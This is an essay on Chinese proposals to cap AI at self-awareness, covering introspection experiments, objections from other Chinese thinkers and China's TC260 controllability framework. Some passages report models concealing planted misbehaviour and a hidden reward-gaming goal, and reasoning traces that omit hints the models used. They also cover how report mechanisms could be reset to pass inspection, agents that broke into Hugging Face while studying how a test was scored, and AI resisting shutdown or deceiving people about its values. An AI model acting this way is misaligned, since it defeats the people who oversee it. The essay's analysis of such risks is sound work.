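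Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, thought AI had already begun to improve itself but did not think slowing down was the main answer, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He also warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. In that case, Gao's restriction would take effect too late unless inspectors could tell that a system was able to rewrite its goals before it did so.

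## Could a limit at self-awareness be defined and enforced?

A regulator applying Zhao's ban would have to define self-awareness in a way inspectors could use and determine which systems had it. The rule would also have to cover the systems that could do the most damage, and developers would need a way to tell when they were about to break it.

### What the law would forbid

A law against self-aware AI could forbid machines that feel, machines that have a model of themselves, or machines that can rewrite their own rules.

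Nobody knows how to establish whether a machine is conscious. In *人工意识* (2025), an essay on machine consciousness, Peking University professor Lin Zuoquan argues that scientists can list many features of consciousness, such as attention and short-term memory, but no such list is enough to prove a system conscious. Lin mentions a 2025 study in which six laboratories tested two leading theories of consciousness on human brains. The results did not fully support either theory. A regulator could not rely on users' impressions either. In a survey Lin cites, 67 per cent of the public thought ChatGPT was conscious, but most researchers think it is not.

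A system's model of itself is easier to detect, but such models are too common to forbid. Zeng's mirror-test robot has one, and so does a warehouse robot that keeps track of its arm and battery.

The ability to rewrite one's own rules is the best candidate for a limit, because it concerns what a system can do. But software can do this to different degrees. A spam filter adjusts itself whenever a user marks a message as junk. An AI office assistant may write itself notes about its user's preferences. Another system might edit the program that runs it, or replace the goal its makers set. All of them change a rule in some sense, so lawmakers would have to define which rules count.

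Yang Qingfeng's work suggests that legislators might find an existing boundary instead of inventing one. In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, Yang (2025) compares the development of AI to a rock that has cracks but has not yet split. Besides the break between tool and agent, he describes a second that opens when a superintelligence becomes a subject with its own knowledge, and a third that opens when AI transforms or threatens human existence.

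Even if Yang is right, the breaks he describes may be in the wrong places for a ban. He already sees a degree of subjectivity in RT-2, a Google DeepMind robot-control model that can work out which nearby object would serve as a hammer. Few people would want to outlaw it. The phrase "a degree of" also fits gradual change better than a break. Yang describes his analysis as philosophical speculation about future possibilities and doesn't claim to prove that superintelligence is possible.

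He does offer one sign that people could test for. A tool doesn't react when people throw it away, but an agent facing shutdown might freeze, copy itself elsewhere or try to change their minds. A test for such behaviour would be useful, but it would not identify self-awareness, because a program that isn't self-aware, like the one that runs the power grid, could also resist shutdown.

If AI develops continuously, lawmakers must choose where to draw the line, but that alone does not make a law unworkable. Drivers become more dangerous gradually as their blood alcohol rises, and police can still enforce a limit because they have an instrument to measure it. An AI regulator needs a similar instrument more than a natural boundary.

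### Can a model report on itself?

The closest thing to such an instrument is a group of experiments on whether language models can report what is going on inside them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted ideas in Claude models, which are made by his employer, Anthropic, and asked whether the models noticed.

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations for a request to talk about dust, for example, and subtracted the average for requests about other words. He treated the difference as the model's internal pattern for dust. He then added this pattern to the activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model succeeded only if it said it noticed something before mentioning the word and also named the idea correctly.

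At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials, and in 100 trials without a planted idea it never claimed to find one. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and makes no claim that the models feel anything. When he didn't explain the set-up and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the idea.

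A test with a 20 per cent success rate could still be useful, because an inspector can repeat it. If the trials were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. But repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely. Even if 100 trials produced no false alarms, the true rate could be about 3 per cent, and ten trials would then produce at least one false alarm 26 per cent of the time. The inspector would need more trials and a rule that required several successes.

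A success is harder to interpret. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with a certain subject. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which anyone can download, distinguished normal trials from injected ones better than chance, but often mistook the manipulated prompt for an injection. When Singh and colleagues added "a changed prompt" to the possible answers, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

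These models may only have noticed that something was odd. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly concludes that models can detect something unusual without reliably identifying it. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could output "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold. Such a rule might detect every injection without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. They conclude that this kind of test cannot show that the models have introspection, not that the models lack it.

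Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) set a more exact task in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They altered a model's activations to insert an idea at one of ten places in a prompt, or at none, and asked the model to name the place. Guessing among the ten places would be right 10 per cent of the time. Three small open models averaged 44, 54 and 66 per cent, although the test used only the ideas that each model had located best in earlier trials.

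The results depended heavily on how they labelled the places. When nothing had been altered, the Llama model correctly answered "none" in 97 per cent of trials with the letters A to J in order, but in only 13 per cent with digits in a shuffled order. In the other 87 per cent, it reported a change that nobody had made. Two inspectors who tested the same model with different labels could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

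Zou and colleagues also found small groups of components that influence whether a model reports changes to its activations. When they reset these components, the models answered "none" more often even though their activations had been altered. A developer could presumably do the same to pass an inspection.

Other experiments test what models can report about habits they have learned. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to make choices, such as which flat to buy, for 100 imaginary characters with random preferences. The training examples showed the choices but not how much weight each character gave to factors such as ceiling height or natural light. The models later reported these weights fairly well, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 between the weights they reported and those they used (1 would be perfect). Practice in reporting raised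 the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. Before any of this training, the models scored close to zero, so common sense does not explain the result. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether it shows introspection.

A regulator could make more practical use of the method in Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Introspection Adapters*. They trained an add-on that leads a model to describe its own learned behaviour, and tested it on 56 models that other researchers had trained to misbehave secretly and not to confess. An automated investigator, allowed ten guesses per model, identified what was wrong 59 per cent of the time with the add-on, against 53 per cent with the next-best method. Another model had 52 planted behaviours, all serving a hidden goal of scoring well with the system that graded it. With the add-on, the model described 16 of the behaviours but never the goal.

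A regulator could infer from this work that some models can report on themselves, but only in a limited and unreliable way. The experiments did not test whether models feel anything or can question a rule and replace it, so the regulator could not infer either. Reading a model's written reasoning would not resolve these questions. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models used hints researchers had planted in their prompts, but only a minority of their reasoning traces mentioned this.

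An inspector could not clear a model just because it failed a test for self-awareness. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model asked whether an idea had been planted in it was most likely to answer "no" whether or not one had been, but it did much better with a different prompt.

An inspector could test more directly for the ability that worries Zhao. The inspector would isolate a system, give it a task for which its instructions keep failing, let it edit those instructions, and see whether it finds the fault. Jiang's imaginary board-game program would pass. Many of today's programming agents might also pass if a user asked them to improve their own instructions, and the regulator would have to decide whether the request matters.

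### AI that builds the next AI

AI companies already use their models to help design new ones. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models to make the ratings.

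Leading a piece of research also doesn't guarantee a good result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Even so, Zhao's criterion is difficult to apply to this work. Suppose a model identifies that one of its developers' training rules makes models flatter people. It drafts a better rule, a researcher approves it, and the company trains the next model using the new rule. The first model has not changed itself, but it has helped change its successor.

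A narrow law that only stopped a model from changing its own rules would still let it work on its successor. A long series of models could each transform the next without any of them breaking the law. A broad law that also covered work on successors would make much of the leading companies' current research illegal. Legislators could compromise by requiring a person to approve every change, so that nobody would need to decide whether a model was self-aware. This would bring the cap close to the rule for keeping AI a tool, and it would depend just as much on careful checking.

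The cap could also miss a serious loss of control. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In August, a *Brief independent investigation* by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to understand how the test was scored.

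One could argue that agents that study how people score them are beginning to examine the rules that govern them, or that they are only pursuing a high score, as a chess program pursues checkmate. People could see that the agents' break-in at Hugging Face was serious and unauthorized without settling that question.

### What inspectors could see

A national regulator could inspect companies in its own country, probably with help from outside specialists who could run tests like those of Shenoy and colleagues. It would need other governments' consent to inspect laboratories abroad. Inspectors would also want access to the models, which companies and governments guard closely.

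| What inspectors could check | What they might find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Large training runs | Small models, and what a large model has learned |
| Training plans and data | Deliberate lessons in changing its own rules | Abilities that arise as by-products |
| Permissions and activity logs | A system that can edit its own instructions, or has tried to | Permissions that a customer adds later |
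| Answers to questions about itself | Some hidden habits | Whatever the model cannot or does not report |

Computing power is the easiest of these to monitor from outside, because large data centres use huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. But nobody knows how much computing power self-awareness requires, if it requires any particular amount. The models that Zou and colleagues tested had only 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so they can run on a single powerful graphics card. Shenoy and colleagues found that their add-on worked better on larger models, but the improvement was gradual, with no obvious place for a limit. The add-on's accuracy on one set of behaviours rose from 38 per cent in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77 per cent in one with 14 billion.

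Permissions would be more informative. A system cannot overwrite its own instructions if the computer blocks it from doing so, and a log can record any attempt. However, a developer may sell a model without this permission to a customer who then connects it to a memory, a programming tool and the file that contains its instructions, perhaps only to make a more convenient assistant. If the combined system can then revise its own rules, it is unclear whether the developer or the customer built the prohibited system.

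A developer might also cross the line during training without knowing it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes earlier research in which models trained on insecure code could state that their code was insecure, although nobody had trained them to describe it. Lindsey thinks introspective ability may continue to develop as models improve in other ways. Lin Zuoquan discusses a hypothesis that a sufficiently intelligent system might spontaneously develop a kind of machine consciousness without human-like feeling, though he does not expect conscious AI within ten years.

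A developer would probably learn that a system had crossed the limit only from later tests. By then the forbidden system would already exist, and someone might have copied it. Punishing only developers who knew what they had made would give companies a reason not to look, while punishing every developer that crossed the limit would leave even a careful company unsure how far it could safely go. Legislators could instead require tests at fixed points during training and excuse companies that promptly reported an unexpected result and stopped, though this would work only if the tests measured the right ability.

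A broad cap could also ban some of the inspectors' methods. Plunkett and colleagues and Shenoy and colleagues trained models to describe themselves more accurately. A law against self-models could forbid that training, and regulators would lose a way of finding hidden behaviour. Zhao's criterion would permit the training, since a model that describes a rule has not changed it. But a model that can describe its own faults may need only permission and a little programming skill to start correcting them.

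### What an imprecise law could still do

Supporters of a cap can reply that a law could stop people from deliberately building self-aware AI without defining exactly where self-awareness begins. Courts often infer intentions from plans, emails and budgets. Suppose a laboratory applies for money to build a machine that will question its goals and replace the ones it rejects. A regulator could refuse permission without knowing whether the project would succeed or exactly when the machine would become self-aware. Investors and universities would also hesitate to support an illegal attempt to build such a machine.

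Such a law could do some good with little downside, because most customers want a machine that does its job and do not care whether it is self-aware. It would be much harder to apply to projects that pursue similar abilities for commercial reasons and under other names. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A law limited to projects openly aimed at self-awareness would not cover this one. Extending the law to any deliberate attempt to build AI able to redesign AI would stop the project, but companies would resist it far more.

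The narrower law would ban only deliberate attempts to create a self-aware machine, so it would not prevent self-awareness from arising by accident. If Zhao is right that this would not happen, the ban might be nearly enough, even with a vague definition, as long as every country enforced it.

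## Why do other Chinese thinkers reject such a limit?

Many Chinese thinkers would see no need for a limit at self-awareness, even if governments could enforce one. Some believe that no machine could become self-aware, and others blame capitalism for the dangers of AI. A third group expects to live with self-aware machines or wants to build them.

### Machines that can never wake up

Liu Fenghe, who wrote about Buddhist wisdom for the Berggruen project, thinks a cap would forbid something nobody can make. He starts from Being (存在), which he takes to be the fundamental nature of the universe and everything in it, and argues in three steps:

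1. Only Being can produce consciousness.
2. Human consciousness is a manifestation of Being that begins and ends, while Being itself does neither.
3. Such a manifestation cannot create another consciousness, so people cannot make a conscious machine.

He sees a computer's perception and calculation as extensions of human abilities. He also blames the world's problems on human ignorance and selfishness, so he wants people to work on their own awakening instead of on the values of machines. An essay from Georgetown University's Berkley Center makes a similar distinction between AI, which imitates some operations of the mind, and prajñā, a deeper wisdom in Buddhism.

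The third step is the weak one, because parents are also passing manifestations of Being, yet they have conscious children. Liu Fenghe could answer that Being, not the parents, makes the child conscious, but then Being might do the same for a machine. Other Buddhist ideas are more favorable to AI, such as the Mahayana belief, mentioned in Big Think, that even non-sentient things have Buddha nature.

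Wang and Ma, two philosophers at Xiamen University, offer a secular reply based on functionalism in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* (2023). They compare a mental state to a mousetrap, which can be made of anything as long as it catches mice. Critics object that we can imagine a machine with a state that plays the role of pain, even though the machine feels nothing. Wang and Ma answer that this objection is disputed, which is true but doesn't settle whether the objection is right.

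Zhao's ban does not depend on whether machines can feel, so he does not have to settle that question. If Liu Fenghe is right, a ban on conscious machines would do little harm.

Ye Liangfang, a law professor at Zhejiang University, reaches a similar conclusion from criminal law. In *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？*, Ye argues that consciousness can neither arise in a machine by itself nor enter it from outside. An AI therefore has no free will and cannot suffer from punishment, so courts should not treat it as a criminal. But if punishment cannot deter a machine, the law has to control it in advance, through the people who build and run it.

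### Who owns the machine?

Yuan Wei, a Marxist theorist at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, names Zhao among those who fear that AI could end human history. Yuan (2021) replies in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* that they assume AI is a kind of human with greater abilities. He rejects this assumption on the basis of historical materialism, Marx's theory that the way a society produces its goods shapes its laws, politics and ideas.

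In this theory, people differ from everything else because they engage in practice (实践), conscious activity that changes the world. For example, a builder pictures a house before building it and learns from the materials along the way. Yuan says AI only carries out instructions and has no purposes or needs, not even an animal's need for food. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without knowing it was playing Go.

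He concludes that AI cannot rule people, and that its benefits and harms depend on who owns it and what their society values. Under capitalism, he expects companies to lay off workers and sell personal data, the rich to turn themselves into superhumans, and rival states to build intelligent weapons. Under socialism, he expects the same machines to give everyone more free time. He accepts that individuals might still use AI to attack one another, but thinks this risk can be controlled. He therefore believes China has an advantage and should keep developing AI.

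A machine can be dangerous without being human or having needs. The power-grid program would lock out its operators whether shareholders or the state owned the grid. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 belonged to the Soviet state and was not run for private profit.

Yuan's own test also raises a problem for China, where private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba develop many of the leading models. The solar-panel factory that replaced most of a workshop with robot arms was also in China. If ownership decides whether AI is safe, China would have to change who owns its AI before it could rely on the advantage he describes.

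He is right that a cap at self-awareness would not address unemployment, surveillance or inequality, but that is a reason to add other rules rather than reject the cap. Another Marxist, Wang Xingfu of Fudan University, allows for both concerns by describing the age of AI in terms of how closely people and machines work together and how autonomous the machines are. A change of owner might transform the working relationship without changing how autonomous the machine is.

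### Sharing the world with them

Wang and Ma agree with Zhao that superintelligence could threaten human freedom and survival. But they reject a limit on AI because they think superintelligence will come anyway, so people should prepare to live with it.

Wang and Ma describe two possible societies. A "homo-intelligence" society has room for only one advanced kind of mind, and each new kind destroys the last. In a "hetero-intelligence" society, several kinds live together and benefit one another. They list nine possible kinds, including genetically enhanced humans, swarms of robots, virtual people and an intelligent planet.

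Wang and Ma call the first society zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is always another's loss, and the second positive-sum, meaning that everyone can gain. They take these terms from game theory but give no payoffs and do not show why the players would cooperate. Mutual benefit is not enough to ensure cooperation. In Zhao's prisoner's dilemma, both countries develop super-AI even though both would be better off if neither did.

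A small model shows what is missing. Suppose a superintelligence and humanity have resources worth R. If the AI shares them, it keeps a fraction s and gains g from human help. If it takes everything, it gets R minus the cost of the fight, c. Sharing is better for the AI only if

sR + g > R − c, which is the same as g + c > (1 − s)R

Let R be 100 and s be one half. If human help is worth 30 to the AI and it would lose 30 in a fight, it gets 80 by sharing and 70 by fighting. If it becomes so capable that both figures fall to 5, it gets 55 by sharing and 95 by fighting. Wang and Ma say that humans would have no advantage at all in a contest with superintelligence, which is close to the second case.

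An AI that cared about people might share anyway. Wang and Ma recommend giving machines compassion and as much human wisdom and consciousness as possible. They think this would probably prevent extinction or enslavement. The society they describe therefore depends more on the AI's values than on the game, and it faces the same doubts as Zeng Yi's hope for a moral AI.

Wang and Ma also want laws, ethics committees like those in medicine, and a global body for the ethics of technology. More radically, they would drop the principle that AI must only obey humans. People could try this with a weak machine and reverse it later, but they might be unable to reverse it with a superintelligence.

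They also argue that a self-aware AI could have moral standing. They draw on the philosopher John Searle, who held that money and public office exist because people declare and accept them. Humans declared their own moral standing, they reason, so a self-aware machine could do the same. But on Searle's account, the declaration would work only if other people accepted it. And if such a machine did deserve moral standing, that would be a further reason not to build one, since people might be unable either to free it safely or to confine it with a clear conscience.

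Later supporters of coexistence have tried to explain how it would work. In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, Sun and Wang worry that while people try to teach AI their values, AI may deceive them about its own, then take over their decisions, and finally reshape what they value. They propose treating humans and AI as two balanced subjects. But if AI already has that much influence, giving it equal status could make the problem worse.

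Scholars at Fudan University propose ethical contracts between people and robots. A monitoring system would look for friction, suspend any conflict it found and leave people to discuss and decide the matter. This could work well with a cooperative robot. But contracts between people usually depend on a court that is stronger than either side, and no such court would exist for a superintelligence.

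### A mind worth having

Gai Fei, another contributor to the Berggruen project (her essay is listed as *When Artificial Intelligence Meets Taoism Religion*), welcomes superintelligence. Followers of religious Taoism seek to transcend ordinary life and become immortal, and their tradition is full of beings more powerful than humans. She thinks a superintelligence, conscious or not, might help people reach transcendence sooner, and could itself join the immortals as a "Digital Celestial". According to Big Think, her historical precedent is the practitioners of inner alchemy who gave up plant foods and swallowed crystals and metals in the hope of making their bodies metallic and durable.

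People who expect to meet immortals may well find a superintelligence less frightening. But Daoist immortals were often people who had transformed themselves, whereas a machine's long life would not lengthen anyone else's. Gai also doubts that people could usefully put human values into a superintelligence, because they know so little about how it would develop. That ignorance seems at least as good a reason not to build it. Robin Wang, a Daoist philosopher in the same project, would judge AI by whether it brings people closer to the Dao, the underlying way of the universe. She would consider a technology a failure if it estranged people from nature or wiped them out.

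Some participants in the Berggruen discussions argued that AI has to be conscious before it can take part in human values. On this view, a chatbot that recommends kindness is only arranging words, and people could begin to teach it values only if it had experiences of its own. This is partly right, since a child learns what cruelty is partly by being hurt. But a pupil who understands a value can also reject it, so a hospital may prefer a machine that reliably follows a rule against harming patients to one that understands the rule and might reject it.

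Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is trying to build something close to what Zhao wants prohibited. In an interview for CGTN's *Chinese philosophy aligns well with development of AI* (2023), he said the future of AI depends on giving machines a "heart". He meant both a system of values, which he takes from Wang Yangming, and a process of learning, which he links to the earlier Confucian Zhu Xi. He said a machine without needs does not know what to do.

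He repeated the case in March 2025 in a feature in the journal *Science*, which his institute and Peking University supported. According to BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025), the institute's own reprint, he compared language models to parrots, which repeat words, and the AI he wants to crows, which pursue goals of their own. His design has three parts:

- **C, cognitive architecture:** how the agent reasons, learns and decides.
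- **U, potential functions:** what it can understand and do in its surroundings.
- **V, value functions:** what it wants.

Zhu's prototype is Tong Tong, a virtual girl in a simulated world. If she comes across a crying baby, U covers her ability to fetch a toy, C covers her reasoning that a toy might help, and V determines whether she fetches it. Peking University says she grew from a curious three-year-old in 2024 into a six-year-old by 2025 who could negotiate for better outcomes. In the abstract of an ICLR talk, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, Zhu calls her a "self-conscious agent" with her own desires and goals. These descriptions come from people involved in the project, and none shows that she can question a rule and replace it.

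On safety, Zhu argues that engineers can inspect an agent's values more easily if those values are written down separately than if they are spread through billions of numbers in a language model. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked him in 2023 how people could control such agents, Zhu said the agents should start in a "cage" and gain freedom gradually as they proved safe.

An agent with desires and a good understanding of people might behave well to get out. Its values could also change as it learned. *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which Zhu co-wrote, uses the term "stopping problem" for the question of where an agent's development ends. The term is an analogy with the halting problem in computing, which has no general solution. If the analogy is close, engineers may be unable to work out in advance what values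 an agent will end up with.

Some of the benefits may not require AI to have a heart. In Caixin Global's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026), a commentator presents Zhu's approach as a Chinese alternative to ever larger language models, and recommends it for medicine and law because systems built this way could explain their decisions. A doctor can use a good explanation even if the machine that gives it has no desires.

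### Engineering the risk down

Some computer scientists accept much of Zhao's account of the danger but reject his proposed limit. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) warns that a conscious general AI might stop obeying people once it surpassed them, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. Yet the paper ends by urging China to train more specialists and prepare for the era of general AI. Its seven authors include Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, and it was part of a Chinese Academy of Engineering consulting project, so these views had a route to officials that Zhao's essays lacked.

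The engineers propose several layers of protection:

- **Interpretability.** Researchers should find out how models reach their decisions, using mathematics and the study of the brain.
- **Restricted values and actions.** Explicit rules should limit what an AI may do, and a monitor should interrupt any action that breaks them.
- **Standards.** Developers should use common model designs, training methods, data sets and security guarantees.
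- **Chosen motives.** Developers should give AI human values and a wish not to hurt people before it becomes superintelligent.
- **Cooperation.** Countries should share research on safety.

Most of these layers would also be useful for ordinary AI, which a cap would not make safer. But the engineers themselves give reasons why the layers might fail against a superintelligence. They consider it practically impossible to write rules for every situation. For example, a monitor could stop a medical AI from exceeding the maximum dose of any drug but miss two permitted doses that are dangerous together. They also think that good behaviour in early tests is weak evidence of later reliability, because a capable system can adapt its strategy, which is a problem for Zhu's cage. Finally, they note that human values evolved over millions of years and that copying them might require simulating a whole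 brain.

Two of their recommendations conflict. They want research into machines that learn how to learn, and hope it will help develop human-like consciousness. But in their conclusion they say that general AI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative. The second recommendation is close to keeping AI a tool, and developers who followed it strictly would have to give up much of the first.

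Wang Yanyu doubts present governance partly because terrorists could misuse the technology. They would ignore a cap as readily as a technical standard, so this counts against both. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, sees a sound logical basis for superalignment, the attempt to keep AI aligned with human aims even when it is far cleverer than people. He is less encouraging about "scientist AI", a proposal for systems that explain the world without pursuing goals in it, and says many people find it too idealistic. Such a system would resemble the mind without preferences that Zhao thinks least likely to do evil.

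### How much is really in dispute

The objectors differ in how much they would lose if a cap came into force.

| View of the danger | Who holds it | What a cap would cost them |
|---|---|---|
| It does not exist | Liu Fenghe, Ye | Almost nothing, because they think nobody can build a conscious machine |
| It lies elsewhere | Yuan | Little, unless the cap distracted people from ownership |
| It is real, but the benefits justify it | Gai, Zhu, Liu and colleagues | A superintelligent guide to transcendence, agents with their own values, or the most advanced general AI |

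Yuan also partly belongs in the first row, because he denies that AI could ever rule people. Wang and Ma fit the last row only loosely, since their main reason for accepting the danger is that nobody can avoid it.

Zhao's real opponents are therefore those in the last row, and his dispute with them depends on whether the benefits they want require a machine that can revise its own rules. Better diagnosis and cheaper legal advice probably do not require one, but Zhu's agents might if they are to keep developing their own values as people do.

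## How do the proposals compare with China's official controllability principles?

The Chinese government has not adopted any of these limits. Since 2017 it has instead asked for AI to be controllable (可控), meaning that people can supervise, direct and stop it. But a standards committee under China's internet regulator has described a risk very like the one Zhao fears. It warned in 2024 and again in 2025 that AI might become self-aware and try to take control from people. The committee recommended emergency switches and regular tests, but left developers free to continue their work.

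### Two meanings of "controllable"

Chinese officials also speak of technology that is "independent and controllable" (自主可控), which means that foreign suppliers cannot cut off China's access to it. Xi Jinping used both phrases at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. He called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", and for China to have its own independent and controllable basic AI hardware and software.

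A system can be "independent and controllable" without being "controllable", and vice versa. A hospital that runs a Chinese model on Chinese chips has an independent and controllable system, even if the model changes prescriptions without being asked. A hospital that rents an American model with a dependable off switch has a controllable system, but the supplier or the American government could cut off access to it. Of the two terms, only "controllable" relates to the philosophers' proposals.

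The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts many of China's technical standards for AI. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists foreign export restrictions on chips and software as a supply-chain risk, and separately lists machines that escape human control as an ethical risk. TC260 also applies the word "controllable" to risks, telling developers to make sure that ethical risks are controllable. A company might do this by offering a product to only a few users, without gaining any more power over the machine.

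Officials have been slow to define controllability. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's security studies centre (CISS), noted that Chinese writing had no established definition of "loss of control" for AI. Li Qiang, the scholar of military law who wrote the entry, proposed that people have lost control if a system does not pursue the objectives they intended, or if they cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The first condition is very broad, since any chatbot that gives a wrong answer has failed to do what its makers intended. The second is closer to what officials usually mean. Neither condition mentions consciousness or self-awareness.

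Li also suggests applying to AI two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it pays, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its operations. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. The hospital has overall control of the medical AI that orders tests and changes prescriptions without asking anyone, because it bought the system and planned its work, but it lacks effective control because nobody ordered any given prescription. Most AI agents now on sale would pass the first test and fail the second, so an official demand for control means little unless it specifies which kind is required.

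### From the 2017 plan to the 2025 action plan

The word "controllable" entered national policy in July 2017 with the State Council's plan for developing AI. The State Council wanted China to lead the world in AI by 2030, and told officials to guard against the risks and ensure "safe, reliable and controllable" development. A plan of this kind directs ministries and local governments but puts no legal duty on companies. It also applies "controllable" to the development of the technology as a whole, which a government could keep on course even if a particular machine went wrong.

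In June 2019 an expert committee set up by the Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight governance principles. Under the heading "safe and controllable", it asked for AI systems to become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, but it set no minimum standard. The committee also wanted continued research into the risks of more advanced AI. The principles were advisory, and there were no fines for ignoring them.

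The same committee wrote the clearest definition in its ethical norms of September 2021, which were also not binding. Under "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信), it said that people should be free to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction or stop a system at any time, so that AI always remains under human control. "Always" is much stronger than "steadily more". But the norms do not specify who has the right to stop a system that many people share, such as a hospital's AI that one patient may want to switch off while another depends on it.

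Xi presented the demand internationally in October 2023 through the Global AI Governance Initiative, a non-binding diplomatic statement. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2024), a government research institute, highlights its call for countries to keep improving AI's safety, reliability, controllability and fairness. The Initiative also repeats that AI should always remain under human control, and opposes countries using technological monopolies to hold others back. It therefore includes both senses of control, though it treats independence as a matter of fairness between states.

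The Chinese government presented its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which is also non-binding, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan lists safety and controllability among its principles, alongside respect for sovereignty and an emphasis on development. Zhao could accept safety and controllability, but his ban needs a world authority that can overrule governments, and a plan based on respect for sovereignty would not create one.

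None of these five documents says that certain kinds of AI must never exist. A reader might infer this from a literal reading of "always under human control", but only by assuming that some kinds of AI cannot be controlled.

### The warning about self-awareness

TC260 released the first version of its Framework, which the internet regulator had arranged, on 9 September 2024. The last ethical risk it lists, after discrimination and disruption of the social order, is that AI will become uncontrollable. TC260 describes AI that might gather outside resources, copy itself, "become self-aware", seek power and try "to seize control from humans". The philosophers had feared much the same loss of control.

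The measures are modest by comparison. At the end of the Framework, TC260 lists technical countermeasures for each risk. For uncontrollable AI it lists only one, that systems in key sectors should have efficient emergency controls. The key sectors are government departments, critical infrastructure, and areas that directly affect public safety and health. A power company would therefore need these controls, but the measure does not clearly cover a laboratory training a new model, where a self-aware machine would presumably appear first.

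Elsewhere TC260 makes two suggestions that would do more to limit AI, though it does not connect either with self-awareness. It says AI systems should not provide services beyond their preset scope, which is close to the demand to keep AI a tool. It also wants the authorities to register systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a threshold, so regulators would at least know which systems to examine. But TC260 does not give the threshold, and one of its general principles is to prioritize innovative development.

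The second version, released on 15 September 2025, keeps the passage and makes it more dramatic, with a heading about AI's "self-awareness" awakening (the Chinese puts the word in quotation marks) and AI escaping human control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), published in China Daily, reports that TC260 now says sudden leaps in intelligence beyond what anyone expected "cannot be excluded". After such a leap, AI might acquire resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humanity for control.

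Zhao doubts that self-awareness would arise this way, without anyone building it in. In TC260's scenario, it appears after a leap in intelligence, along with several other dangerous abilities, so the authorities would need to monitor capability as well as intentions. The scenario's wording is weak evidence for this, however, because the Chinese and English versions that Tsinghua CISS prints side by side differ. The Chinese lists the stages one after another, while in the English the leap would enable AI to do these things and could "drive" it to seek power.

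TC260 offers more in reply than it did in 2024:

- **A principle.** TC260 added the prevention of loss of control to its governance principles, and wants AI to remain under human control at all times.
- **Human decisions.** People should build a control system into the critical stages of AI, so that humans keep the final say.
- **Switches.** Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point to "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.
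- **Tests.** Developers should regularly check whether a model might get out of control.
- **Grades.** According to SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, there are now five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it.

The circuit breaker is the nearest official equivalent of Zhao's detonator, but a person has to notice the danger and trigger it with one click. It is therefore less likely to destroy a useful system by mistake, but it is useless against an AI that hides what it is doing. TC260 treats the circuit breaker as one of the main safeguards, whereas Zhao would not rely on such a device without a prohibition.

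The passage's importance is open to dispute. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said on the regulator's website that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. But self-awareness is one of nearly thirty risks in the second version. Sheehan and Singer, who study China at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, say that control over politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far and expect that to continue.

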